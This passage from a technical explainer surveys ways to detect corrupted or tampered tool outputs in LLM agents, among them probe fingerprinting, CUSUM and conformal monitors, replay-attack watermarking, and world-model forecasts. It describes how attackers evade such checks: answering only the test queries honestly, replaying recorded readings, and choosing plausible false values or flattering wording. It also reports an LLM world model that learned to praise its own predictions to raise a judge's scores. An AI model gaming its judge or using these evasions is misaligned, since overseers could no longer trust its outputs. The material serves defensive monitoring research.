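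ProbeID had to output a decision in each of these cases. Because 12 queries are so few, limits based on the bound would have let it decide only 69 of the 450 cases, all correctly. Checking whether the answers were identical worked as well as ProbeID's difference score on this benchmark.

### Eleven weeks of real tools

To see how ordinary tools change, Chen and colleagues sent the same queries to 59 tools on 16 public MCP servers eleven times over 77 days. Excluding three cases caused by the test setup, the answers from seven tools changed by more than their usual variation, even though the servers' version numbers stayed the same.

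| Tools that changed | Difference from the first answers | Course over time |
|---|---|---|
| Three tools after a reinstallation | 0.80 to 1.00 | One jump, then constant |
| Current weather | 1.00 | Constant from the first day |
| Weather forecast | 0.48 to 0.71 | Up and down |
| Air quality | 0.23 to 0.29 | Up and down |
| Documentation recommender | 0.10 after one day, 1.00 after 55 | Gradual rise |

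The three tools in the first row changed through their software supply chain. Their servers depend on a library but accept a wide range of its versions, so reinstalling the same server can bring in a different one. Here, the new version changed the wording of error messages. The other four tools changed because of the online services they query. The exact cause of the recommender's change is unknown, but two other tools on the same server didn't change.

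A single jump therefore suggests a software change but doesn't prove one, since the current-weather tool also reached 1.00 on the first day and stayed there. A record of reinstallations would help to tell the two cases apart. None of the seven changes was evidence of an attack. The weather tools were right to change their answers, so fixed stored answers are unsuitable for checking tools like these.

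The shop has the same problem, because nobody can store next Friday's correct stock count in advance. Its agent could request last Monday's count, which should always be 118. This would expose a tool that returns made-up past counts, but not one that falsifies only today's count.

### Corrupted calls in an agent's work

Chen and colleagues finally tested ProbeID in an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B. The agent worked on 16 tasks with mathematical, medical and unit-conversion tools that the researchers had replaced with faulty versions. To find the corrupted answers, they sent each call again to the original tool. This table compares two ways of scoring the test queries:

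| Check | Test queries sent | Corrupted calls | Tasks affected | Calls refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93 | 15 of 16 | 0 |
| Size of difference, up to 512 queries per check | 126,428 | 20 | 9 of 16 | 102 |
| Identical or not, up to 32 queries per check | 8,412 | 22 | 8 of 16 | 84 |

The first two settings gave similar results in two repetitions. With the check, the share of corrupted calls fell from 6.3 to 1.7 percent, which is a fairer comparison than the number of corrupted calls because the agent also made fewer calls overall. ProbeID refused no calls to the original tools. But every task counted as a success under the benchmark's own scoring, with or without the check.

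Testing for identical answers needed far fewer queries because a wrong conversion often changes only one field of a long answer. This test counts that change as a complete mismatch, even though the answers differ only slightly. The researchers chose this setting after seeing earlier results and ran it once, so its advantage needs confirmation.

The calls that stayed corrupted all came from two tools. One computes the determinant of a matrix that the agent has already stored under a name. ProbeID's queries used names that didn't exist, so the original and the faulty tool returned the same error. The other tool converts units in batches, and ProbeID could generate only seven different queries for it, none of which triggered the fault. More queries of the same kind would not have helped in either case.

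Rare faults can also go undetected even when the queries reach them. In a separate study, ProbeID used all of its stored queries to test 22 replacement tools that gave wrong answers on one input in twenty. It accepted 14 of them because its limits allow for chance differences. Stricter limits, which the researchers added afterwards, caught these replacements. But with the score based on the size of the difference, they also rejected every legitimate update that changed a tool's answers.

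An attacker who controls the server and learns which queries are tests can answer those correctly and falsify the rest. Choosing the test queries secretly from a large collection makes this harder, but sending the whole collection in every check reveals all the tests.

Tools that change something, such as the shop's ordering system, need a separate test copy, because a test query could otherwise place a real order. In an experiment with a counter that goes up with every call, ProbeID couldn't identify even the original tool until each test started with a fresh copy.

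## Why does a predictor that reads the faulty outputs stop noticing the fault?

A predictor that updates itself with a tool's outputs adjusts to a lasting fault just as it would to a lasting change in the world. Its forecasts move towards the faulty values, and the residuals shrink until the monitor can no longer detect the fault. This can happen within a few calls.

### A three-degree error

Suppose the true temperature stays at 15 degrees, but the weather tool starts reporting 18. Healthy residuals have a standard deviation of one degree, as before, but this example leaves out the noise. An adaptive predictor starts at 15 and moves halfway towards each new reading, while a fixed predictor stays at 15. For each predictor, a CUSUM adds up the residuals, subtracting an allowance of 0.5 per reading, and raises an alarm when the total reaches 5.

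| Reading | Adaptive forecast | Residual | CUSUM | Fixed forecast | Residual | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 3 | 2.5 | 15 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 15 | 3 | 5.0 (alarm) |
| 3 | 17.25 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 15 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 17.625 | 0.375 | 3.625 | 15 | 3 | 10.0 |

From the fourth reading on, the adaptive predictor's residual is smaller than the allowance, so the sum falls. It peaks at 3.75 and never reaches the alarm threshold of 5, however long the fault lasts. Ordinary noise could still push it over the threshold during the first few readings, but after that an alarm is no more likely than with a healthy tool.

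If the predictor corrects a share K of its error at each step, an offset δ leaves this residual at the nth faulty reading:

δ(1 − K)ⁿ⁻¹

A slower predictor therefore leaves more time for detection. With K = 0.1, the residuals are 3, 2.7 and 2.43, and the alarm sounds at the third reading. But even a slow predictor can miss a gradual fault, as a moving baseline can. If the tool's error grows by r at every reading, the residual levels off at r/K, which can be below the allowance.

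Absorption also makes a repair look like a fault. Once the predictor has adapted to the faulty value of 18, the first correct reading of 15 gives a residual of −3. A monitor that reacts to single large residuals would flag the repair just as it would flag the original error.

A fixed predictor avoids this problem but raises alarms about real changes. If a warm front raises the true temperature from 15 to 18 degrees, a healthy tool returns the same numbers as the faulty one did, and the fixed predictor raises the same alarm at the second reading. Choosing a different K can't separate the two cases. Faster adaptation reduces alarms about real changes but hides more faults.

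A language model that reads earlier tool outputs before predicting the next one is also an adaptive predictor. Or's search monitor may have had this problem, since it missed most faults when the agent adapted continually.

### The Kalman filter and its innovations

Control engineers have studied the same problem in power grids, vehicles and chemical plants. Their standard predictor is the Kalman filter, from which Or's monitor borrows. For a single quantity, such as the temperature in a cold store, its steps at every reading are:

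forecast = a × previous estimate + b × control input

innovation = reading − forecast

new estimate = forecast + K × innovation

Here a describes how the temperature changes on its own, and b describes the effect of the cooling system. The innovation is another name for the residual. The filter sets K = P/(P + R), where P is the variance of the forecast error and R is the variance of the sensor noise. If P and R are equal, K is 0.5, as in the weather example.

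The usual monitor for these innovations is the chi-squared detector. It squares each innovation, divides the result by the innovation's variance in a healthy system, and adds up the last T values. In a healthy system with one sensor, each value averages 1, so the sum averages T. With T = 10, an alarm threshold of 18.3 gives false alarms in 5 percent of windows.

In the weather example, the squares of the shrinking residuals are 9, 2.25, 0.56 and so on, which add up to 12. The detector's average therefore rises from 10 to as much as 22, and an alarm is quite likely. But about a dozen readings after the onset, the large values have left the window and the alarm rate is back near 5 percent, so the detector has almost no chance of catching the fault after that.

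### Replayed measurements

An attacker who replays recorded readings can remove even that first chance to detect the fault. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (Naha, Teixeira and colleagues, 2020) cites Stuxnet, malware that sent harmful commands to centrifuges in an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and replaced the true measurements with recorded ones to stay hidden. Such an attacker needs no model of the plant, because the recorded values already look like readings from a healthy system.

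*Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Goyal, Somarakis and colleagues, 2022) shows why the chi-squared detector fails, with a proof that compares the filter during the replay with the same filter during the recording. The filter receives the same readings both times, so only its starting point differs. In a simple filter without a controller, the difference between the two forecasts changes by a factor of a(1 − K) with each reading. If this factor lies between −1 and 1, the difference shrinks to zero.

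Suppose the cold store filter's forecast at the start of the replay differs by 4 degrees from its forecast at the start of the recording, and the factor is 0.5, so the difference halves with each reading. After five readings it is only 0.125 degrees. From then on, the filter produces practically the same innovations as during the recording, when nothing was wrong, so the detection rate converges to the false-alarm rate. With a controller, the result holds if the controller's dynamics are also stable, which engineers normally want.

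*A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (Chen, Cecilia and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to a class of nonlinear systems. There too, an innovation detector may raise an alarm only right after the replay begins. If the system repeats itself, the attacker can wait until the start of the recording matches the current readings. A shop with a regular weekly pattern would be vulnerable to someone who starts replaying a recorded Monday on a Monday.

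Engineers could instead design the filter so that the difference grows, which would soon expose the replay. But Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker could then destabilise the whole system just by replaying old data.

### A secret random input

Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking*, distinguish passive detectors, which only observe a system, from active ones, which disturb it slightly to test its response. Watermarking is an active method in which the controller adds a secret random number e to every command and the filter includes the expected effect, b × e, in its forecast.

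In a healthy cold store, the secret random numbers affect the prediction and the reading equally, so their effect cancels out of the innovation. A replayed reading contains the effects of old random numbers instead. If the controller secretly reduces the cooling enough to warm the room by half a degree, the prediction includes the rise, but the recording doesn't, so the innovation is half a degree too low. Noise easily hides one such difference, but over many readings the innovations are correlated with the secret numbers, which doesn't happen in a healthy system.

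The strength of this evidence is easy to calculate for a system with one sensor. Let q be the variance that the watermark adds to a single reading and d the factor by which each reading shrinks the difference between the two forecasts. Both are relative to a healthy innovation variance of 1. Goyal and colleagues' result then gives the innovation variance under replay as

v = 1 + 2q/(1 − d²)

The 2 appears because the forecast contains the effect of the new watermark and the recording that of the old one. Naha and colleagues use a CUSUM on the innovation and the watermark together. Its average evidence per reading is

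D = ½ (v − 1 − ln(v − q))

Without a watermark, q is 0, v is 1 and D is 0, so the evidence never accumulates. With q = 0.25 and d = 0.5, v is 1.67 and D is 0.159. At the threshold of 6.91, the delay is about 6.91/0.159, or 43 readings. The table gives the delays for three watermark strengths.

| Effect of the watermark on a reading (standard deviations) | Delay using innovations only | Delay using innovations and watermark |
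|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | about 1,100 readings | 204 |
| 0.5 | 89 | 43 |
| 1 | 10 | 8 |

Weak watermarks are therefore of little use, especially to a monitor that ignores the secret numbers. Naha and colleagues simulated a system of four water tanks and found the same steep rise in detection delay when the watermark was weak. In another simulated system, their CUSUM test detected replays sooner than an earlier watermarking test at the same cost.

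A watermark can severely disturb the system it is added to. When Goyal and colleagues simulated a chemical process with three tanks, adding a watermark raised their measure of fluctuations in water level and temperature from 0.01 to 111. This case is extreme because the watermark's variance was 100 times that of the natural noise, and the pumps and heater amplified it. Designing the controller and watermark together improved the measure of detectability only from 3.12 to 3.36 for the same amount of fluctuation.

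Porter and colleagues prove detection only for attacks that continue indefinitely, and only as the monitor's window grows without limit, so a brief replay may go undetected. A watermark also doesn't reveal a constant offset. If a tool adds three degrees to live readings, those readings still respond to the secret input and the correlation stays at zero.

None of these control studies involved a language model, but the shop's agent could try something similar by ordering a random number of pieces near 100 and checking whether the stock count rises accordingly. If the variation had half the standard deviation of the ordinary residuals, detection would take about 43 orders according to the table, which is most of a year at one order a week. A nonce in a signed answer detects a replay at the first call without disturbing anything, as long as the server can be trusted. A watermark is more useful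 when the sensor itself may be compromised, but the agent's actions must affect what the sensor measures, so a watermark can't authenticate a weather report.

### An energy agent with a shifted belief

*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) shows absorption in an agent that tracks electricity demand using German data and adjusts generation. A statistical filter, not a language model, maintains the agent's belief about the level, trend and volatility of demand. At every step, a language model receives the old belief, the new reading, the updated belief, a forecast and the chosen action, then explains the action to the operator in one sentence.

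For ten hourly steps, the researchers added 600 MW to each demand reading. The agent's belief moved a little further from its proper value at each step, until it was 490 MW too high, or about 0.9 percent of the grid's capacity. It recovered within three steps after the false readings stopped.

GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini each explained all ten steps. An explanation counted as a warning if it named a discrepancy between the reading and the earlier trend, called the reading suspicious or recommended a check. None of the 30 did. At the last false reading, the tool reported 52,780 MW when the true value was 52,180 MW. The agent's belief had reached 52,640 MW, so the reading was only 140 MW above it. The paper quotes only one of the 30 explanations, in which GPT-4o called the agent's action "a routine response".

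The false reading was also 480 MW above the forecast that GPT-4o mentioned, so some sign of the fault remained. But a gap of that size was hardly unusual, because the agent's average error on healthy data was about 403 MW. The prompt also discouraged suspicion by instructing the model to explain why the agent had chosen its action and to focus on practical implications, "not the math". The model received only one step at a time, so it couldn't detect a series of high readings either.

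The 30 explanations are a small sample, and they are less informative than their number might suggest because they all come from the same ten consecutive steps, with one size of offset. Raval and colleagues did not run a simple detector for comparison, and they acknowledge that the offset may have been too small for any sensible monitor to flag.

A rough calculation suggests that a simple detector could have caught the offset, but late. If healthy errors are independent and normally distributed, an average size of 403 MW corresponds to a standard deviation of about 505 MW, which makes the offset 1.2 standard deviations. A CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5 would take about eight readings to detect it, provided that its forecast didn't absorb the offset. Hourly forecast errors are usually correlated, so the detector would probably raise more false alarms than this calculation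 assumes.

The filter's noise settings put the sensor noise at 2 MW, so a chi-squared detector based on them would have flagged most of the healthy readings as well as the false ones.

Another test suggests that the explanations might have been uncritical even if the fault had been clearer. For each model, the researchers selected 20 steps where the agent's action was in the wrong direction and its planner had a better option. GPT-4o and Claude each justified the wrong action in 16 cases, and Gemini in 19. The prompt again presupposed that the agent had a good reason, which probably raised these numbers. The researchers suggest giving the explainer a second, independent estimate of demand, but haven't tested this.

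### Faulty outputs in the reference data

Conformal test martingales can stop detecting a fault when faulty outputs join the history used for ranking, even though they make no forecast that the fault could corrupt. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) describes this effect, known as test-time contamination.

Suppose a tool gives ten healthy outputs and then develops a fault so severe that every faulty score exceeds every healthy one. The first faulty output has a p-value of 1/11. By the tenth, half of the 20 scores come from the faulty tool, so the p-value can be anything up to 0.5. With the bet used earlier, which multiplies the capital by 0.5/√p, capital staked when the fault begins typically grows about eightfold by the thirteenth faulty output, far short of the thousandfold gain needed for an alarm, and then shrinks. With 100 healthy outputs before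 the fault, the same bet typically passes the thousandfold mark at the sixth faulty output. Contamination is therefore most harmful when the healthy history is short or the fault is small.

The obvious remedy is to compare new scores only with a fixed set of healthy ones. But a small set gives an inaccurate picture of healthy behaviour, and a gambler could profit from that inaccuracy even if the tool were fine. Liu and colleagues build on a method that subtracts a penalty from every bet. The bet gains only if a score's rank, expressed as a share of the reference set, differs from ½ by more than a margin. One valid choice is

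margin = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of healthy scores and δ the accepted chance that the margin is too small. With n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.136. A one-degree error in the weather tool raises the average rank from 0.50 to 0.76, well beyond the margin. A half-degree error raises it to 0.64, which exceeds the margin by so little that detection could take extremely long. With 1,000 healthy scores, the margin falls to 0.043 and the half-degree error becomes detectable.

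Late faults also take longer to detect, because the gambler loses money on bets placed while the tool is healthy. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier method's detection delay grew about ninefold when the change came after 4,000 healthy observations. Their version reserves some money for a new gambler at every step, so one always starts with fresh funds just after the fault begins. When changes came after 4,000 to 8,000 healthy observations, it detected them two to five times faster than earlier methods on simulated data and artificially corrupted images.

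A fixed reference set still can't show whether it was the tool or the world that changed. If the weather becomes harder to forecast in spring, residuals from a correctly working tool will rank unusually high against a reference set from winter.

### Alarms on clean data

A monitor that shares its data with an adaptive predictor can miss faults because of absorption, but it can also raise far too many alarms. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models that forecast numerical data, not in LLM agents. An adapter used each model's recent errors to correct its forecasts, and a conformal martingale monitored the same errors for harmful changes.

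The researchers tested three versions of the monitor with three forecasting models and five public datasets, including weather, traffic and electricity use. They ran each combination three times without injecting faults, and all 135 runs raised at least one alarm. Some alarms may reflect genuine changes in the data, but the researchers also found a problem with the test's assumptions that can produce alarms when nothing has changed.

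The models forecast 96 steps ahead, and the monitor scored a new forecast at every step. Consecutive forecasts therefore share 95 of their 96 future values. One odd value affects 96 scores in a row, which can cause the martingale to falsely signal a lasting change. The martingale's guarantee requires exchangeable scores, and scores from overlapping forecasts aren't exchangeable.

Tool outputs can overlap in the same way. Suppose that every morning the shop's sales tool returns total sales for the past seven days. One busy Saturday raises seven consecutive totals, even though the tool and the customers' habits haven't changed.

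To isolate this effect, Han and colleagues simulated data in which nothing changed. The standard form of the martingale raised a false alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when every forecast had fresh noise, in line with its 5 percent limit, but in 58 or 59 when the noise overlapped. In the real datasets, monitoring only every 96th score cut the number of clean runs with an alarm from 45 of 45 to 10 or 11, depending on how soon the true values became available. The shop could likewise check only every seventh total, but it would then get evidence only once a week.

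The adapter's own learning can also cause alarms. In another simulation without any change, the adapter was still estimating the size of ordinary noise when monitoring began. As the estimate improved, the scores rose from about 90 to 96, and all 60 runs raised an alarm. With the noise estimate fixed, only 1 to 3 runs did. Fixing the estimate didn't help on the real datasets, where all 45 clean runs still raised alarms. The standard martingale also raised alarms in all 45 clean runs when it monitored the original models' errors without any adapter, so adaptation isn't the only cause.

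Han and colleagues then introduced a lasting change and ran an e-detector on two sets of errors. On the errors of the original, frozen models, it raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, and in none of the matching clean runs. On the adapter's errors, it raised no alarms. The adapter had adjusted to the change within 96 steps, while the frozen models' scores stayed at 14 to 17 times their usual level. Self-monitoring can therefore both raise alarms on clean data and miss a lasting change. The comparison was an exploratory follow-up, and the e-detector's usual guarantee doesn't apply because the scores are dependent.

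Using the frozen model for everything would make forecasts less accurate after real changes. On four of the five datasets, the adapter's error after a change was 16 to 73 percent of the frozen model's, but on the weather data it was 2 to 323 times the frozen model's. Over whole test periods with realistic delays in feedback, the adapter did worse than the frozen model in 29 of 30 comparisons. These results concern one adapter, and another method the researchers tried improved forecasts on all the datasets except weather.

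An operator can keep both predictors, using the adaptive one for decisions and the fixed one for monitoring. In the weather example, the adaptive forecast settles at 18 degrees while the fixed one stays at 15, and the gap remains visible as long as the fault lasts. The fixed predictor needs occasional updates as the seasons change. Those updates have to use readings checked against another source, because updating it from the tool's own outputs would make it adapt to the fault too.

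## Can a language model predict tool outputs well enough to check them?

A language model can often catch a tool output that contradicts something it has already read, but it usually can't check new information reliably. Even when its history contains no faulty outputs, its prediction may be too vague to expose a fault, or precise but wrong. The model may also make the same mistake as the tool, and an attacker can choose a false value that is consistent with the model's prediction.

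### How a vague forecast slows detection

Suppose a predictor's errors on a healthy weather tool follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s, the spread of the forecast. A fault then adds d degrees to every reading. For a residual r, the log-likelihood ratio is

ℓ(r) = (d × r − d²/2) / s²

While the fault lasts, r averages d, so each reading adds on average

D = d² / (2s²)

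With the earlier threshold of 6.91, the delay is about 6.91/D. For a one-degree error, this gives:

| Spread of the forecast (degrees) | Evidence per reading | Readings until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | about 14 |
| 2 | 0.125 | about 55 |
| 5 | 0.02 | about 350 |
| 10 | 0.005 | about 1,400 |

If a forecast's spread is ten times as large, detecting the same fault takes a hundred times as long. The spread is often large because an agent usually calls a tool to learn something it doesn't know. In arithmetic, the spread can be close to zero, which helps explain why the models that Sun and colleagues tested rejected many answers from a broken calculator.

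The formula also assumes that the errors are independent from call to call, which is false if the model always predicts a lower temperature than the city's actual one. The monitor can measure this constant error while the tool is working correctly, then subtract it. But if the tool was faulty from the first call, the monitor can't separate the model's error from the tool's fault. In that case, if the constant error has a spread of 10 degrees, no number of readings can supply more than 0.005 units of evidence for a one-degree fault.

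### How well models predict outputs

A world model predicts what the environment will return after an action. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents two language world models trained on more than ten million recorded interactions with terminals, search engines, MCP tools and other software. Its benchmark contains 2,170 real outputs. Another language model compares each prediction with the real output and scores the prediction's format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality, for a total between 0 and 100.

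| Model | MCP tools | Web search | Terminal | Average of seven areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, large version | 68.2 | 37.8 | 57.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1 | 37.3 | 53.7 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.9 | 35.1 | 59.2 | 56.6 |
| Large version's base model, without this training | 68.3 | 30.8 | 55.3 | 54.7 |

A prediction can score well for its format even when its facts are wrong, so these scores don't mean that the best model predicted 59 percent of outputs correctly. Three judges all rated factual accuracy the weakest of the five qualities. The scoring also accepts some errors that a tool checker would need to catch. If a file existed before the agent started work, its predicted contents only need the right format and plausible values. The same rule would probably apply to the shop's stock count, so a prediction of 46 could score as well as the true 37.

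In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured prediction accuracy more directly. They trained a small Qwen model to predict the next observation in two text-based games. A judge model then decided whether each of 1,200 new predictions correctly described the effect of the action. Training raised the share judged correct from 46 to 57 percent in ALFWorld, a game of household tasks, and from 37 to 72 percent in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory.

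An agent's success at tasks is weak evidence of how well it predicts. Che and colleagues also trained the model to predict observations taken from unrelated steps, which lowered its prediction accuracy in ALFWorld to 27 percent. When the game supplied a list of possible actions, this model succeeded in 35 percent of attempts, compared with 37 percent after training on the right observations and 11 percent before any training. An operator would therefore have to test an agent's predictions separately before using them to check tools.

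Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026), in *False Prophets*, tested harder cases. They studied world models as a safety check, where an agent asks what a command would do before running it. They had a language model write 700 short scripts meant to be difficult to predict, ran them in a sandbox and compared the results with the predictions. This table shows how often the smaller version of Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the exit code, which reports success or failure, and the exact output:

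| Difficulty | Exit code correct (%) | Output correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in the script | 100 | 96 |
| Code that resembles a familiar routine | 100 | 91 |
| Long computations | 72 | 48 |
| Details of particular software versions | 95 | 41 |
| Chance or timing | 94 | 31 |
| Very long outputs | 87 | 25 |
| State of devices, networks or the clock | 87 | 5 |
| All scripts | 91 | 48 |

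An attacker can therefore mislead this model most easily by making the result depend on facts it doesn't have. Hidden instructions, which often mislead other language models, had little effect on it. A second world model, from Meta, predicted only 23 percent of the outputs correctly.

A checker that rejected every output that differed from the forecast would have rejected 52 percent of these correct outputs, and 95 percent of those that depended on the outside environment. The rates would be lower on ordinary scripts, but agents usually call tools to learn about the outside environment. A checker could allow small differences, though a generous allowance would also let false values through.

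### Confident forecasts that are wrong

In *False Prophets*, Qwen-AgentWorld erred towards predicting success. It predicted the exit code correctly for 97 percent of scripts that finished normally, but for only 31 percent of those that ended in an error, although there were only 13 of these. If used to check tool outputs, such a model would tend to flag accurate reports of failure and accept false reports of success.

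A model's training data can also bias it towards outdated values. Suppose a supplier raised its price last month, but the model's training data contains only the old price. Without other information about the price, the model would assign a higher probability to a stale copy of the price list than to the current one.

In a sequential detector, it matters where the wrong forecast enters the calculation. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) writes each step of a CUSUM as

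ln( p(x) / q(x) )

where q is the forecast for a healthy process and p is a forecast that can adapt to the data after a change. As with the earlier bets, a poor p only slows detection, so a language model could supply p before each output arrives without weakening the guarantee on false alarms. If the model supplies q, however, the guarantee depends on its forecast of healthy outputs. Suppose the weather forecast has a spread of one degree but is always two degrees too low. A CUSUM that looks for a one-degree error then gains 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 per healthy reading. It raises a false alarm after about five readings, when the intended average is at least 1,000.

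*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a confident but wrong prediction in ALFWorld. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to cool a mug in the fridge while standing across the kitchen from it. Its world model predicted that the mug would become cool, but the game returned "Nothing happens." The game was right, because the agent had to be at the open fridge. The agent never recovered and stopped at the limit of 50 decisions. A checker that rejected the game's answer for contradicting the prediction would have discarded the only evidence of the mistake.

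### When agent and checker make the same mistake

If a tool returns a falsehood that the model would have produced itself, comparing the output with the model's prediction won't reveal the error. Using a different model as the checker doesn't always help, because different models often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97 percent of the time on one set of benchmarks. A Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has said publicly that they are related. More accurate models made more similar errors, so a better checker may be more likely to share a good agent's errors.

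More recent measurements in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) show the same problem. When models failed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. For almost every question, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

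For numerical forecasts, correlation limits how much several models can reduce the spread. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Among human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If k forecasts each have variance s² and their errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

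s² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

With three models and ρ = 0.77, this is 0.85s². Asking all three would cut the delay in the weather example only from 1,400 readings to about 1,200. If their errors were independent, the delay would fall to about 460.

These figures come from exam and forecasting questions, and the correlation for tool outputs could be lower or higher. An operator could measure it on outputs whose true values are known. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines a suitable score, which is the number of cases where both models give the same wrong answer divided by the number where at least one is wrong. If at least one model is wrong in 30 cases and both give the same wrong answer in 12 of them, the score is 0.4, and comparing the two models would not reveal the error in those 12 cases. To allow for questions with an especially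 tempting wrong answer, the paper compares each pair's score with a baseline estimated from other models.

An evaluator is not necessarily independent of the agent just because it is a different model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that shared data and internal representations can make an agent and its evaluator fail together. A second model that reads the same false document as the agent may also accept it.

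### False values that look true

An attacker doesn't have to wait for a falsehood that the model happens to believe. Suppose the model expects 38 pieces on the shop's shelf on Friday, with a spread of 10. The true count is 37, and the agent orders only below 40. An attacker who reports 40 prevents the order. For a normal distribution, the extra surprise compared with the true count is

(40 − 38)²/200 − (37 − 38)²/200 = 0.015

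on the same log scale as the threshold of 6.91, so this output is practically as plausible as the true one. Replaying Monday's 118 would add about 32.

One of the faults that Tao and Yin injected reverses the sign of a change but keeps its size, so a company's growth of 3 percent becomes a decline of 3 percent. Without other information about the company, a model might rate both as equally plausible.

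The wording around a value can also affect a language model's judgment of it. During training, Qwen-AgentWorld learned to add praise for its own predictions, such as a claim that the operation had succeeded with every field filled in correctly. This raised its scores from the judge model without making the predictions more accurate. An attacker might influence a language-model checker by adding similar claims to a tampered output.

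There is also a limit that no improvement to the checker can remove. Let c be everything the agent has read before the output arrives. Let H(o | c) be the probability that a healthy tool returns output o, and F(o | c) the probability that a faulty or dishonest one does. A test raises an alarm with probability a(o, c), which may depend on the output and the context in any way. Its two rates are

false alarms = Σ H(o | c) × a(o, c)

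detections = Σ F(o | c) × a(o, c)

If H and F are the same, the two sums are equal, so a test that rejects 20 percent of the false outputs also rejects 20 percent of the true ones and does no better than rejecting outputs at random.

Suppose an agent requests a count for a new product and, given its context, every number from 0 to 200 is equally likely. If an attacker returns a random number from that range, no test that uses only that number and the agent's context can detect the tampering better than chance.

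Accumulating evidence across calls doesn't help if H and F are identical at every call, given all the earlier outputs. The likelihood ratio is then always 1 and its logarithm 0, so the CUSUM never changes. Any other detector's alarm times have the same distribution with and without the fault.

Tampering is hard to detect when it changes a value by much less than the value normally varies. If a correct count varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 10 and an attacker adds 3 to it, the best possible test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate catches only 9 percent of the false counts when it checks each one separately.

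The limit applies only to tests that use that context alone. A larger language model reading the same text would still be subject to it, but a hand count or the till's sales records would add information that differs between the true and the false case.

### Testing the agent's own probabilities

Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, come closest to testing whether an agent's model can recognise bad tool outputs from its own probabilities. They used Qwen3-8B and customer-service tasks from a simulated online shop. In each task, they compared the true result of one order lookup with up to three replacements: an error message, a result with the order's status changed to a different valid one, and a result with the payment method's identifier changed to one that didn't belong to the customer.

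For each result x, they calculated the average surprise per token

S(x) = −(1/n) ln P(x)

where n is the number of tokens and P(x) is the probability the model gives to the whole text. They did this once with only the tool's description as context and once with the full history, and subtracted the first value from the second. For all 53 true results the difference was negative, because the history made them easier to predict. A contradiction with the history should bring the difference closer to zero.

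| Replacement | More surprising given only the tool's description | Less helped by the history | Most likely next action changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | 53 of 53 | 45 of 53 | 15 of 22 |
| False payment identifier | 18 of 37 | 30 of 37 | 0 of 16 |
| False order status | 25 of 46 | 26 of 46 | 6 of 20 |

The last column covers only the tasks in which the model wasn't already almost certain of its next action.

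The false identifier stood out in 30 of the 31 tasks where the correct one appeared earlier in the history, and in none of the other six. The model could therefore detect a direct contradiction between two pieces of text. The false status gave no clear signal, even though in some tasks the shop's rules and the customer's description would have shown it was false. In eight tasks, nothing in the history contradicted the false status.

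The false status was harder to detect than the error message, and also more dangerous. In 15 cases it changed the model's most likely action, at that step or a later one. The new action altered the shop's records in 9 of those cases and was never a check of the current state. When an error message changed the most likely action, the new action was to read the current state again in 16 of 28 cases.

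These results don't give a detection rate. Xu and colleagues compared each false result with the true result of the same call, which a working monitor wouldn't have. They didn't set an alarm threshold or measure the false alarm rate. Averaging over a whole record can also hide a small change. If one false token in a 200-token record adds 10 units of surprise, the average rises by only 0.05.

They also tested single outputs rather than a series. No published test seems to have fed an agent's forecasts of tool outputs, or the probabilities it gives them, into a sequential detector of bad outputs, so the spread-and-delay formula and the limits above can only suggest how such a detector would perform.

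Related experiments on models' own text are discouraging. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a sequential monitor that compares how unlikely each generated token was with the model's average uncertainty. On artificial data, it raised alarms on 63 percent of healthy streams and caught only 42 percent of streams in which the model confidently repeated itself. When a model is certain of a token, both quantities are close to zero, whether the token is right or wrong. In *CURA* (2026), which monitors agents that operate computers, token probabilities distinguished false claims of completion from true ones less well than several signs in the agent's behaviour did.

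Mousist (2026), in *Behavioural self-monitoring for autonomous earth observation agents*, applied a CUSUM to a model's answers about incoming data. The model estimated what share of each satellite image showed water, clouds, land and three other classes. Mousist asked for these estimates with six differently worded prompts and measured how much the answers disagreed. A separate CUSUM for each class added up this disagreement over 675 increasingly degraded images. The monitor worked without the correct answers, but it measured only the consistency of the model's estimates and did not compare a forecast with an output.

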